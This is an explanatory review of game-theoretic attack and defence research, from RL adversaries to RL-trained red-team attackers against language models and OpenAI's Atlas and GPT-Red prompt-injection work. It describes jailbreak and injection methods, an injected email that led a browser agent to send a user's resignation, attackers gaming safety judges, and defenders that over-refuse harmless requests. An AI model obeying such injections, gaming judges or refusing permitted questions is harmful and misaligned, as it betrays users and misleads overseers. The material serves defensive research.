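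*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan, Wu and colleagues, places an attacker between an RL agent and its environment. The attacker can change the environment's state or the agent's observation, action or reward, within limits that keep the attack stealthy. The paper divides each time step into four stages, one for each kind of interference. The attacker's state grows from s to (s, o), (s, o, a) and (s, o, a, r) as the observation, action and reward appear. The agent's policy is fixed and determines the probability of each action, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, which the paper calls a meta-MDP. Its discount factor is the fourth root of the original discount factor γ, because four stages make up one original step.

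Any standard planning method can therefore find the optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the attack from a polynomial number of samples. Both results require a fixed policy and an attacker who sees every stage. If the attacker can alter rewards, the rewards must also take a finite number of values.

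If the agent has a memory, the attacker's state has to include the same history, so there is at least one state for every possible history. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so the theorem does not make it practical to compute an optimal attack on a chat model.

The defender's problem is harder because the defender has to find a policy that does well against the best attack on that policy. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from false observations, such as the errors in the car's sensor readings in the crosswalk test. The agent has to infer the true state from misleading evidence, which is hard even if the attack never changes.

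An optimal defence is often tractable when there are no false observations. This requires that the agent sees the full state and that the attacker is either purely adversarial or has a finite number of steps. In the finite case, the defender works backwards from the last step. It calculates the attacker's best reply to each possible action, then picks the action with the best result. The resulting defence is Markovian, meaning it ignores earlier history. The paper does not establish whether a defence that uses history could do better.

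In a demonstration on a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had 20 steps to reach a goal without entering lava, and it earned a total reward of 3 when there was no attack. The attacker could act only in two regions at the edges, but it lowered the total to −100 with false observations and to −160 by changing the agent's moves. With the optimal defence, the agent took a path between the two regions and earned 3 again. This was possible only because a safe path of the same length existed.

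### A guard that covers one attack at a time

An optimal defence anticipates the best reply, while a developer often just patches against the last attack. Suppose that a defender can guard against attack X or attack Y, but not both. The attacker's success rates are:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against X | 10% | 50% |
| Guard against Y | 70% | 10% |

If the defender guards against X, the attacker's best response is to switch to Y, which succeeds 50% of the time. When the defender then guards against Y, the attacker's best response is to return to X, which succeeds 70% of the time. The defender guards against X again, and the cycle repeats forever. A developer who replays the last attack after each patch will measure a 10% success rate every time and may conclude that the patches work.

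The actual harm depends on who reacts faster. If both sides take equally long to respond, the attacker's average over the cycle is 35%. If the attacker responds almost immediately and the defender spends equal time on each guard, the average is close to 60%.

The cycle also makes the attacker's problem non-stationary. An attacker that pools equal amounts of data from both guards will estimate that X succeeds 40% of the time, which is not its actual success rate against either guard.

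The defender can do better by choosing the guard at random. If it guards against X with probability q, attack X succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.6q and attack Y with probability 0.1 + 0.4q. The attacker will use whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two probabilities equal. This happens at q = 0.6, where both attacks succeed 34% of the time. The attacker can likewise guarantee itself 34% by using X 40% of the time and Y 60%. Neither side can gain by changing only its own mix, so this pair of mixes is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium rate is well below the 50% that the better fixed guard allows, but more than three times the rate measured in the replay.

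### Who moves first

The 34% figure depends on the attacker not being able to see which guard is active. The attacker may know the 60:40 rule, but not the outcome of each random draw. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions give the same result, so the defender loses nothing by publishing its rule.

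| What each side knows | Best defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The defender sees the attack before choosing | Guard against that attack | 10% |
| The attacker knows the rule but not the draw | Guard against X 60% of the time | 34% |
| The attacker sees the active guard | Always guard against X | 50% |

The first row shows what a replay measures. In the last row, choosing at random weakens the defence, because an attacker who sees each draw of the 60:40 rule would succeed 58% of the time. The attacker studied by McMahan and colleagues likewise sees the agent's action before interfering, so their tractable defences need no randomness. A developer who relies on a random defence therefore has to check whether an attacker can easily probe for the active setting before the real attempt.

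The order of moves matters more when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a successful X is worth twice as much to the attacker as a successful Y, while both harm the defender equally. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the equilibrium success rate is still 34%. But if the defender commits to guarding against X 81% of the time, the attacker still slightly prefers X, which succeeds only 21% of the time.

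*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses this leader-and-follower structure for an opponent that chooses its policy after seeing the learner's policies so far. Researchers also apply game models to language models. In *CoER* (2026), for example, an attacker plants text in an agent's tool results and can base later injections on the effects of earlier ones.

### Defences that track queries

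Defences that react to attacks are well studied in image classifiers. Some attacks need only the label that a classifier returns. The attacker starts with an image that already receives the desired label and gradually changes it to look more like a different image, checking that the label stays the same. This can take thousands of similar queries, which a defence can look for. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes defences that store past queries and reject a new query, or ban the account, if it is too similar to an earlier one. A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but also affects more ordinary users.

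One of these defences, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then introduced attacks that first learn about the defence from its responses. These attacks raised the success rate against recent defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, responded with a defence that analyses a graph of the links between queries. They report that it resists these adaptive attacks better than earlier defences.

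*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer et al., 2023) models this contest as an Adversarial Markov Game, in which attacker and defender take turns and each sees only part of the state. The paper calls an attack designed with knowledge of the defence "adapted" if its settings stay fixed, and "self-adaptive" if it adjusts them according to the target's responses, here through RL. If one side's policy is fixed, the other faces a partially observable MDP, so most of the paper's experiments train one side at a time.

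When a query comes too close to the last one it flagged as malicious, the defence returns the classifier's second-ranked label. It doesn't reject the query, because a rejection would give the attacker information. The self-adaptive version uses RL to set the distance that counts as too close. The defence ignores accounts and addresses because an attacker can use many of them. In the tests, about half of the queries came from simulated ordinary users.

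The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An attack succeeded if it brought the altered image within a distance of 3 of the original. The average starting distance was 20. BAGS searches at random, while HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary between two labels. Each percentage comes from 100 test attacks of up to 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
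|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Self-adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed settings | Fixed settings | 0% | 7% |
| Self-adaptive | Fixed settings | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed settings | Self-adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Self-adaptive | Already trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Already trained, then frozen | Self-adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn at once, best run for the attacker | | 5% | 23% |
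| Both learn at once, best run for the defender | | 0% | 1% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary but insufficient. The fourth row supports the claim that they are insufficient, since self-adaptive attacks usually beat the defence with fixed settings. The evidence that they are necessary is that adversarial training of the classifier left HopSkipJump's success at 100% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.7% to 87.8%, while the active defences lowered that accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. But the need for an active defence depends on how well training works. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training alone reduced HopSkipJump's success from 73% to 30%. A classifier that made no errors within the allowed distance would not need to track queries.

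The zeros against a frozen attack resemble the 10% in the guard example, because the defence had just trained against that attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that success oscillates as the two sides take turns and eventually levels off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. But a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value, so the runs in the last two rows, which end at 23% and 1%, can't both have reached it, although differences in reward settings may explain part of the gap. They acknowledge that the usual guarantees of convergence don't hold when both sides learn simultaneously.

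A defence trained against one attack also gave limited protection against another. Feng's method, with HopSkipJump as its base, succeeded 50% of the time against the already trained defence, the same rate as against Blacklight. Training the defence against Feng's method lowered the rate to 5%. Both figures may understate how well the method works, because it normally relies on seeing rejections and this set-up never showed any.

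In the guard example, the 60:40 rule never changes and no attacker can do better than 34% against it, although the paper also argues that any defence with an unchanging policy becomes exploitable. Adaptation is useful for finding such a rule and for revising it when a new attack appears.

### A target that chooses among several policies

A target can adapt without retraining by switching between policies prepared in advance. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues do this for simulated walking robots whose sensor readings an attacker can falsify. The robot picks one policy at random for each whole episode. After each episode, it gives more weight to policies that earned high rewards.

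They measure regret, the reward that the robot loses compared with always using the policy that turns out to be best. With K policies, T episodes and a maximum reward of H per episode, the average regret relative to the prepared set is at most

2H √( K ln K / T )

For five policies and 800 episodes, this allows a loss of about 20% of the maximum reward. In the experiments, the robots reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

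The bound applies only to policies in the set. Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee low regret against all possible policies, and that some problems require at least 2ᴴ prepared policies to come close to the best result, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is over a million policies. These are worst cases, and in practice three policies were enough to improve on earlier methods.

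The robots earned more reward than those trained with three earlier methods, both without an attack and against the strongest one. Hopper averaged 3,652 without an attack, compared with 3,616 for the best earlier method, and 2,896 against the strongest attack, compared with 2,579. HalfCheetah averaged 7,095 without an attack, compared with 6,289, and 4,411 against the strongest attack, compared with 4,269. For both robots, the lead under the strongest attack was small compared with the variation in reward between episodes. The robots also did better than two of the earlier methods when attacks came and went, but these attacks followed a schedule or occurred at random and did not respond to the robot's choices. An attacker that expects the target to adapt should look for an attack that hurts even the best policy in the set. In the guard example, that attack is the 40:60 mix of X and Y.

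A defence that chooses among several models benefits only if the models have different weaknesses. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence that answered each query with a randomly chosen image classifier, against an attacker with full access to the gradients. Successful attacks on single adversarially trained classifiers took a little over eight rounds on average. Switching among three such classifiers raised this only to 9.7, because their gradients pointed in similar directions and progress against one usually helped against the others.

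### Training against a population of opponents

Patching against the latest attack corresponds to training against a single opponent. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of policies for each side. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) describes its usual form:

1. Play every policy in one population against every policy in the other, and record the results in a table.
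2. Calculate the equilibrium mix for this table.
3. For each side, use RL to train a best response to the other side's mix.
4. Add the new policies to the populations and repeat.

In the guard example, suppose the defender's population starts with only the guard against X, and the attacker's with only attack X. The attacker's best response is Y, which joins its population. The equilibrium of the enlarged table uses only Y, so the defender adds the guard against Y. The table now contains the whole game, its equilibrium is the 60:40 rule, and neither side can improve on it. If step 2 instead put all the weight on the newest opponent, the endless cycle would result, because a defender that trains only against Y has no reason to keep guarding against X.

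In the worst case, the populations have to include every possible strategy, but the process often ends much earlier. Populations can help even without an equilibrium calculation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), simulated robots trained against one, three or five attackers. The robots that trained against a population coped better with unfamiliar conditions. Training against a single attacker sometimes made a robot slightly less robust than ordinary training did.

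### When best responses are only approximate

With large neural networks, step 3 becomes unreliable. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that RL isn't guaranteed to find a good best response, especially in complex tasks. This also affects exploitability, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium, which is the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response. If the defender always guards against X and the attacker always uses X, the attacker could gain 40 percentage points by switching to Y and the defender could gain nothing, so exploitability is 40 points. But if the attacker's training never finds Y, the measured value is zero and the process stops at an apparent equilibrium of 10%. When responses are approximate, measured exploitability is only a lower bound, much like the success rate in a static test.

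The amount of computation is another obstacle, because every round requires new training runs. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) reduces the amount of simulation by training each response against a single opponent instead of a random mix. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses new policies by how well the enlarged population represents the full game, and needs significantly fewer rounds than earlier versions of the method. Neither change guarantees that RL will find the strongest attack.

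An equilibrium is also usually a mix, but a developer may want to deploy a single network. *XDO* (2021) describes neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to imitate the average of a player's past best responses. Each new response trains against the opponent's average policy, not just its latest one. In the guard example, the defender would guard against X whenever X made up more than 40% of past attacks. Its choices would keep switching, but the share of rounds in which it guarded against X would approach 60%.

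For large networks, the guard example explains why patches can cycle and why replays look reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee a ceiling like the 34%, because that figure requires a complete list of attacks and an exact best response to every mix. Superhuman Go programs trained by playing themselves have still lost to attackers trained to beat them. Developers who train attackers and language models together face a much larger space of possible moves, and have no proof that the training will reach an equilibrium.

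## How are attackers trained against language models that are repeatedly patched?

An attacker trained with RL tends to repeat what has already worked. Once it has found a few prompts that earn a high reward, a new idea usually scores lower, so its attacks become more and more alike. Researchers call this mode collapse. It is a problem for developers who want to use the attacks as training data, because a target that has learned to refuse one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to others.

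*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from three earlier kinds of attacker. One, trained with a basic RL method, repeatedly wrote almost the same question about access to a secure network. Another received a bonus for novelty, which changed its wording but not its topic. The third used GFlowNet, the more varied sampling method from *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, but kept asking how to find out where someone lives. To address this repetition, *Active Attacks* patches the target during the search so that known attacks stop earning a reward.

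### Patching the target during the search

The GFlowNet attacker does not simply look for the highest reward. It learns to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the reference model, from which the attacker starts, would write x. The reward r(x) is the average probability of harm that a judge assigns to the target's replies, and β controls how much the reward counts. In principle, the attacker keeps producing some of every kind of attack that works.

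These shares can be very unequal, though. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the ideal attacker writes a prompt with a reward of 0.9 e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as an equally natural prompt with a reward of 0.5. If a patch then lowers the first reward to 0.1, the second prompt becomes 55 times as common as the first. The patch doesn't show the attacker where the other weaknesses are, but it reduces the share of patched prompts, so prompts that exploit the other weaknesses make up more of what the attacker writes.

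Active Attacks repeats this cycle:

1. The attacker writes prompts, the target replies and the judge scores the replies. The attacker trains on these scores for 1,000 steps.
2. Every prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a collection that grows throughout the run.
3. The target writes a refusal to each collected prompt under an explicit instruction to refuse. It then trains to give the same refusals without the instruction.
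4. The attacker returns to its starting weights and loses its record of past attempts.
5. The new attacker starts on the patched target.

The full run has 5,000 steps, so it involves five attackers and four patches. Each patch uses the whole collection, so the target can learn to resist old and new attacks together. The defender in the guard example, by contrast, kept reopening old weaknesses.

After the last round, Yun and colleagues train one more attacker to imitate all the collected prompts, then train the target to refuse 1,024 prompts taken from that attacker. The patches made during the run therefore serve mainly to steer the search. For the smallest target, these patches took 1 hour 18 minutes, about 6% of the 22 hours 34 minutes spent training the attacker.

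The variety of the attacks grew each round and levelled off after about five rounds. Variety is usually measured by comparing the meanings of sentences numerically. Yun and colleagues found that this measure can be high even when all the attacks fall into one category of harm, so they also measured how the attacks were spread across the judge's 11 categories. The example prompts from Active Attacks covered six categories, while those from each earlier attacker covered one. The experiments did not test the patches and the resets separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

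### Defence rates and the 400-fold gain

The targets were four small open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. An attack counted as successful if Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, gave a probability of harm above 50%.

Yun and colleagues measured the defence rate, the share of attack prompts that fail, averaged over prompts from six attack methods, including Active Attacks itself. The average was 39.59% for the unmodified targets, 91.00% after training on GFlowNet's prompts, and 99.71% after training on prompts from Active Attacks.

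More than half of the difference between the last two figures comes from the Active Attacks prompts, which resemble the training data of only one of the two sets of targets. Without the prompts from either of these two methods, the averages are 94.1% and 99.7%, so the advantage is smaller but remains.

The paper's best-known claim is that "cross-attack success" improved from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. These figures measure attacks in opposite directions, rather than results before and after a change. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on prompts from Active Attacks. Because GFlowNet's success rate is so close to zero, the ratio between the two figures varies enormously from target to target.

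| Target | Active Attacks against the GFlowNet-trained target | GFlowNet against the target trained with Active Attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | About 450 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | Undefined |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | About 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | About 120 |

Even the larger figures are uncertain. For the Qwen target, the standard deviation across three runs was about 25 percentage points.

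Comparing Active Attacks and GFlowNet on the same targets is more informative. Against targets trained on prompts from the two simpler RL methods, Active Attacks succeeded 49% to 55% of the time and GFlowNet 37% to 39%. Against the unmodified targets, GFlowNet succeeded 97% of the time and Active Attacks 89%. So patching the target during the attacker's training made the attacks slightly less effective against an unprotected model but more effective against models trained on other methods' attacks.

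Training on prompts found against the smallest target also gave nine larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, defence rates between 97.5% and 99.4%. However, the test prompts also came from attackers that had trained on the small target. No attacker trained against any of the finished models, so the 99.71% score, like other static scores, puts no upper limit on a new attacker's success rate. The attacks were also very short, with at most 20 tokens per prompt and 30 per reply.

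### One model in both roles

The target in Active Attacks changes only between rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which the attacker and the defender both change at every step. The two share the same weights, and an instruction sets which role the model plays. The attacker rewrites a seed request so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious, and the defender replies. In each role, the model first writes reasoning that the other role does not see.

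The classifier WildGuard labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Suppose the two parts of the defender's reward are worth one point each. The defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It also gains a point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and otherwise loses a point. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total.

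If half of the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always makes the right choice averages 2. Without the second part of the reward, both would average 1. Smaller rewards encourage the attacker and defender to use the correct format, and encourage the attacker to keep the seed's intent.

Training is delicate when the attacker and defender share weights, because the same weights have to serve opposite goals. Liu and colleagues found it critical to compare each output only with others from the same role. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and the defender wins 90% of the time. The average across both roles is 0, so every failed attack has an advantage of −1, and training mostly pushes the attacker away from whatever it just did. If each role has its own average and standard deviation, a failed attack has an advantage of only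 −0.33 and a successful one has an advantage of 3, so each rare success has nine times the weight of a failure.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. In the proof, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, which would score at least 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

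The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the theorem does not prove will happen, and if a refusal never earns less than 0. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The theorem also covers only the part of the reward in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper treats the other rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But that rule excludes the refuse-everything strategy on which the proof relies. The proof would then need another permitted defender that is safe against every prompt, and the paper does not show that one exists.

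In the experiments, self-play reduced mode collapse. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed model used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker did not use any one tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. However, the attacks were least varied when self-play ran without the private reasoning, so a changing target was not enough by itself to keep them varied.

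Self-play also helped the defender in the ablations. Of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, 74.2% succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B. Training against fixed attacks lowered this rate to 51.4%, and self-play lowered it to 27.2%, although self-play used 50% more training samples. Both methods made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the win rate fell from 36.9% to between 21% and 23%. Adding training on ordinary answers to self-play brought the win rate back up to 38.1%, but attack success rose to 37.2%.

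### Separate models for attack and defence

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing weights between attacker and defender inevitably causes conflicting updates, so it trains two separate models. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also keeps the attacker and defender separate. Both methods train each side with GRPO while the other stays frozen.

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
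|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Updates | Both roles at every step | One side for a number of steps, then the other | One side at a time, switching every 10 steps |
| Attacker's reward | Negative of the defender's, plus correct format and keeping the seed's intent | Negative of the defender's, plus correct format | How far the reply meets the harmful goal, plus the quality of the attack prompt |
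| Defender's reward | Harmless replies and correct decisions about refusing, plus correct format | Harmless replies and correct decisions about refusing | Failure of the attack on harmful requests, helpfulness on harmless ones |
| Judge in training | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4.1 |

MAGIC's theory also sets a stricter condition for the defender than Self-RedTeam's. It uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback exists for every prompt, every reply that the defender might give in this equilibrium is safe. An average reward above zero does not guarantee this when replies are random. For example, a defender that earns −1 for an unsafe reply and 0.5 for a safe one still averages 0.35 on a prompt if 10% of its replies are unsafe. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge,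 computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and their training only approximates it.

The argument against shared weights is plausible, but MAGIC's main ablations do not include a version with shared weights. MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, its RL algorithm and the attacker's preparation, so its better results could have other causes.

Both methods that use separate models for the attacker and defender train the attacker before the two compete. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train theirs on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with written reasoning. AdvGRPO starts with an attacker that has already trained against a frozen model. If both sides start untrained, the defender soon dominates because weak attacks are easy to block. Nearly every attack then earns the same reward, which gives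 GRPO little training signal.

AdvGRPO also scales each kind of reward separately before adding them. Otherwise, a score that varies by 0.5 between attempts would outweigh one that varies by 0.05. Its main ablation measures how often WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Version of AdvGRPO | Attack success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% | 5.4 |
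| Switching sides at every step | 22.9% | 6.6 |
| Rewards added without separate scaling | 30.4% | 14.9 |
| Attacker without earlier training | 32.1% | 16.9 |

The last two versions look worse, but the evidence is weak. There were only three runs, and the 10.3-point difference between the full method and the last row is about as large as its standard error. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker was more robust than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, which gives some further support for starting with a strong attacker.

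An earlier method, AdvGame, also has two models but trains them on pairs of better and worse outputs because its developers found GRPO unstable. However, every version of AdvGRPO in the ablation trained stably. In DuoGuard, Liu and colleagues instead patch a separate safety classifier by training it against the attacker.

AdvGRPO's attacker suffered mode collapse even though its target kept changing. It settled on a narrow set of framings, and neither of two published remedies solved the problem. A bonus for less predictable wording increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other remedy kept token choices varied but did not change the dominant strategy, which makes sense because an attacker can phrase one idea in thousands of ways. *Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones but does not test this. Attacks stayed more varied in Active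 Attacks, possibly in part because it uses resets and keeps a permanent collection of successes, and AdvGRPO does neither.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

Some prompts earn the attacker a reward only because the judge scores them wrongly. Yun and colleagues list a question about the standard treatment for tetanus among their successful attacks. The target gave an ordinary medical answer, and Llama Guard 2 flagged the answer because one of its categories covers specialized medical, legal and financial advice. If such a prompt enters the collection, the next patch trains the target to refuse a harmless question.

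An attacker can also earn a reward without doing the intended task. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's intent. MAGIC's reward has a similar loophole, because whether the defender should have refused is based on the seed's label. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question and the defender answers it, the defender loses the refusal points and the attacker gains them. Self-RedTeam avoids this by judging the rewritten request instead of the seed.

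AdvGRPO adds fixed rules to its judge. Its attacker sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so a prompt with code blocks, headings or numbered lists earns no reward for quality. To stop the defender from evading the judge by changing language, AdvGRPO gives zero reward for a reply to an English request if more than 30% of the reply's letters are non-Latin. Such rules take little compute and are reliable, but they only block tricks that someone has already noticed.

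Changing the judge is a more general check. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard. It outperformed the version trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains don't seem to depend on WildGuard's particular errors. Attacks also succeeded less often after self-play when two other judges scored them. These results don't rule out errors that all the judges share.

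Tests by other teams gave more mixed results. On a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona that has no rules, Liu and colleagues report that self-play lowered attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. Wen and colleagues tested the published model with Qwen3Guard and found almost no change, from 32.7% to 32.3%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports a drop from 39.3% to 36.6%. Differences in model version and test settings may explain some of the disagreement. All three found a large improvement on WildJailbreak.

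MAGIC's main results use Qwen3Guard for both training and testing, which may favour MAGIC over Self-RedTeam. In that comparison, ready-made attacks on HarmBench requests succeeded 23.7% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 5.5% against MAGIC. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4o was the judge and PAIR rewrote its prompts for each model, with rates of 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC. The strongest attack in this second test succeeded against MAGIC 54.7% of the time.

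### Refusals of harmless requests

A target can reach a perfect defence rate by refusing everything. LLM-LAT, a defence that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B. But it also cut the share of questions the model answered on XSTest, a test made of safe questions that sound dangerous, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Active Attacks does not rule out this possibility. Its final training data contains only attack prompts and refusals, with no harmless requests to balance them. Yun and colleagues found no general loss of ability on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their questions do not resemble harmful requests, so the tests would not reveal a target that had become too cautious. The 99.71% may therefore have come with some unmeasured loss of usefulness.

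The methods that train both the attacker and the defender include harmless requests and measure how often the defender refuses them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using some figures from the AdvGame paper. The first column below shows how often WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded. The other columns show how many harmless requests the model answered, including those in WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones.

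| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

None of these methods is best on every measure. AdvGame was the most resistant to attacks but refused nearly a fifth of XSTest's safe questions. The stronger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer but also raised its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 4.4% to 11.2%. The figures for Self-RedTeam again differ. Liu and colleagues report that it answered 96.0% of XSTest's safe questions, while Wen and colleagues report 90.4%.

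The results also depend on the starting model. Liu and colleagues applied self-play to a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety training had been removed. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%. With the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests answered fell to 52.8% after self-play without private reasoning, compared with 93.6% after the full method. Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning for this difference, but the full method also included training on ordinary answers, which may account for part of it.

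MAGIC's ablation on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the main benefit of an adapting attacker may be fewer unnecessary refusals.

| Version of MAGIC | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Prepared attacker, frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
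| Attacker without preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method let through more harmful requests than any other trained version, but it still cut their success rate by more than two-thirds compared with the original model, and it answered almost as many harmless requests. The version without an attacker refused half of WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes, and the version with a frozen attacker refused nearly a fifth of XSTest's questions. A developer who looked only at attack success rate would have chosen the version with the unprepared attacker, which refused about one harmless request in nine.

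## What happened when OpenAI trained an attacker alongside its models?

The co-training studies so far used small models and mostly short attacks. OpenAI has trained attackers against its own commercial models with far more computation, and uses the attacks they find to train the next version.

### An attacker for a web browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is an early account of training an attacker alongside a model. Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent that reads pages and emails, clicks, and types for the user. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text can therefore try a prompt injection.

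OpenAI used RL to train a language model to write such injections. While it reasons, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. As with MemGhost, only one text reaches the real target, but here the attacker can first revise and retest its draft, several times if necessary. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to users, and it hopes that the attacker's access to this reasoning will help the company find attacks before outsiders do.

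The company gives three reasons for using RL:

- Harmful tasks such as a bank transfer take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. RL can handle such delayed rewards.
- An attacker built on a frontier model improves whenever the underlying model does.
- RL can turn extra computation into more attempts and more learning, much as a human attacker tries things and adapts.

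The attacker got the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. The company also uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards. It can feed techniques from real attacks into the same process. By December 2025, one round of this process had produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so the update's effect is hard to judge. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever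 be fully 'solved'".

### What GPT-Red can change and see

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's training as the largest safety training run on record.

The threat model lets GPT-Red change only one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one in which a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter or replace. It can also query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the target did in response, often with the probability of each token. An outsider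 could realistically make the changes GPT-Red is allowed to make, but would normally see less than it does.

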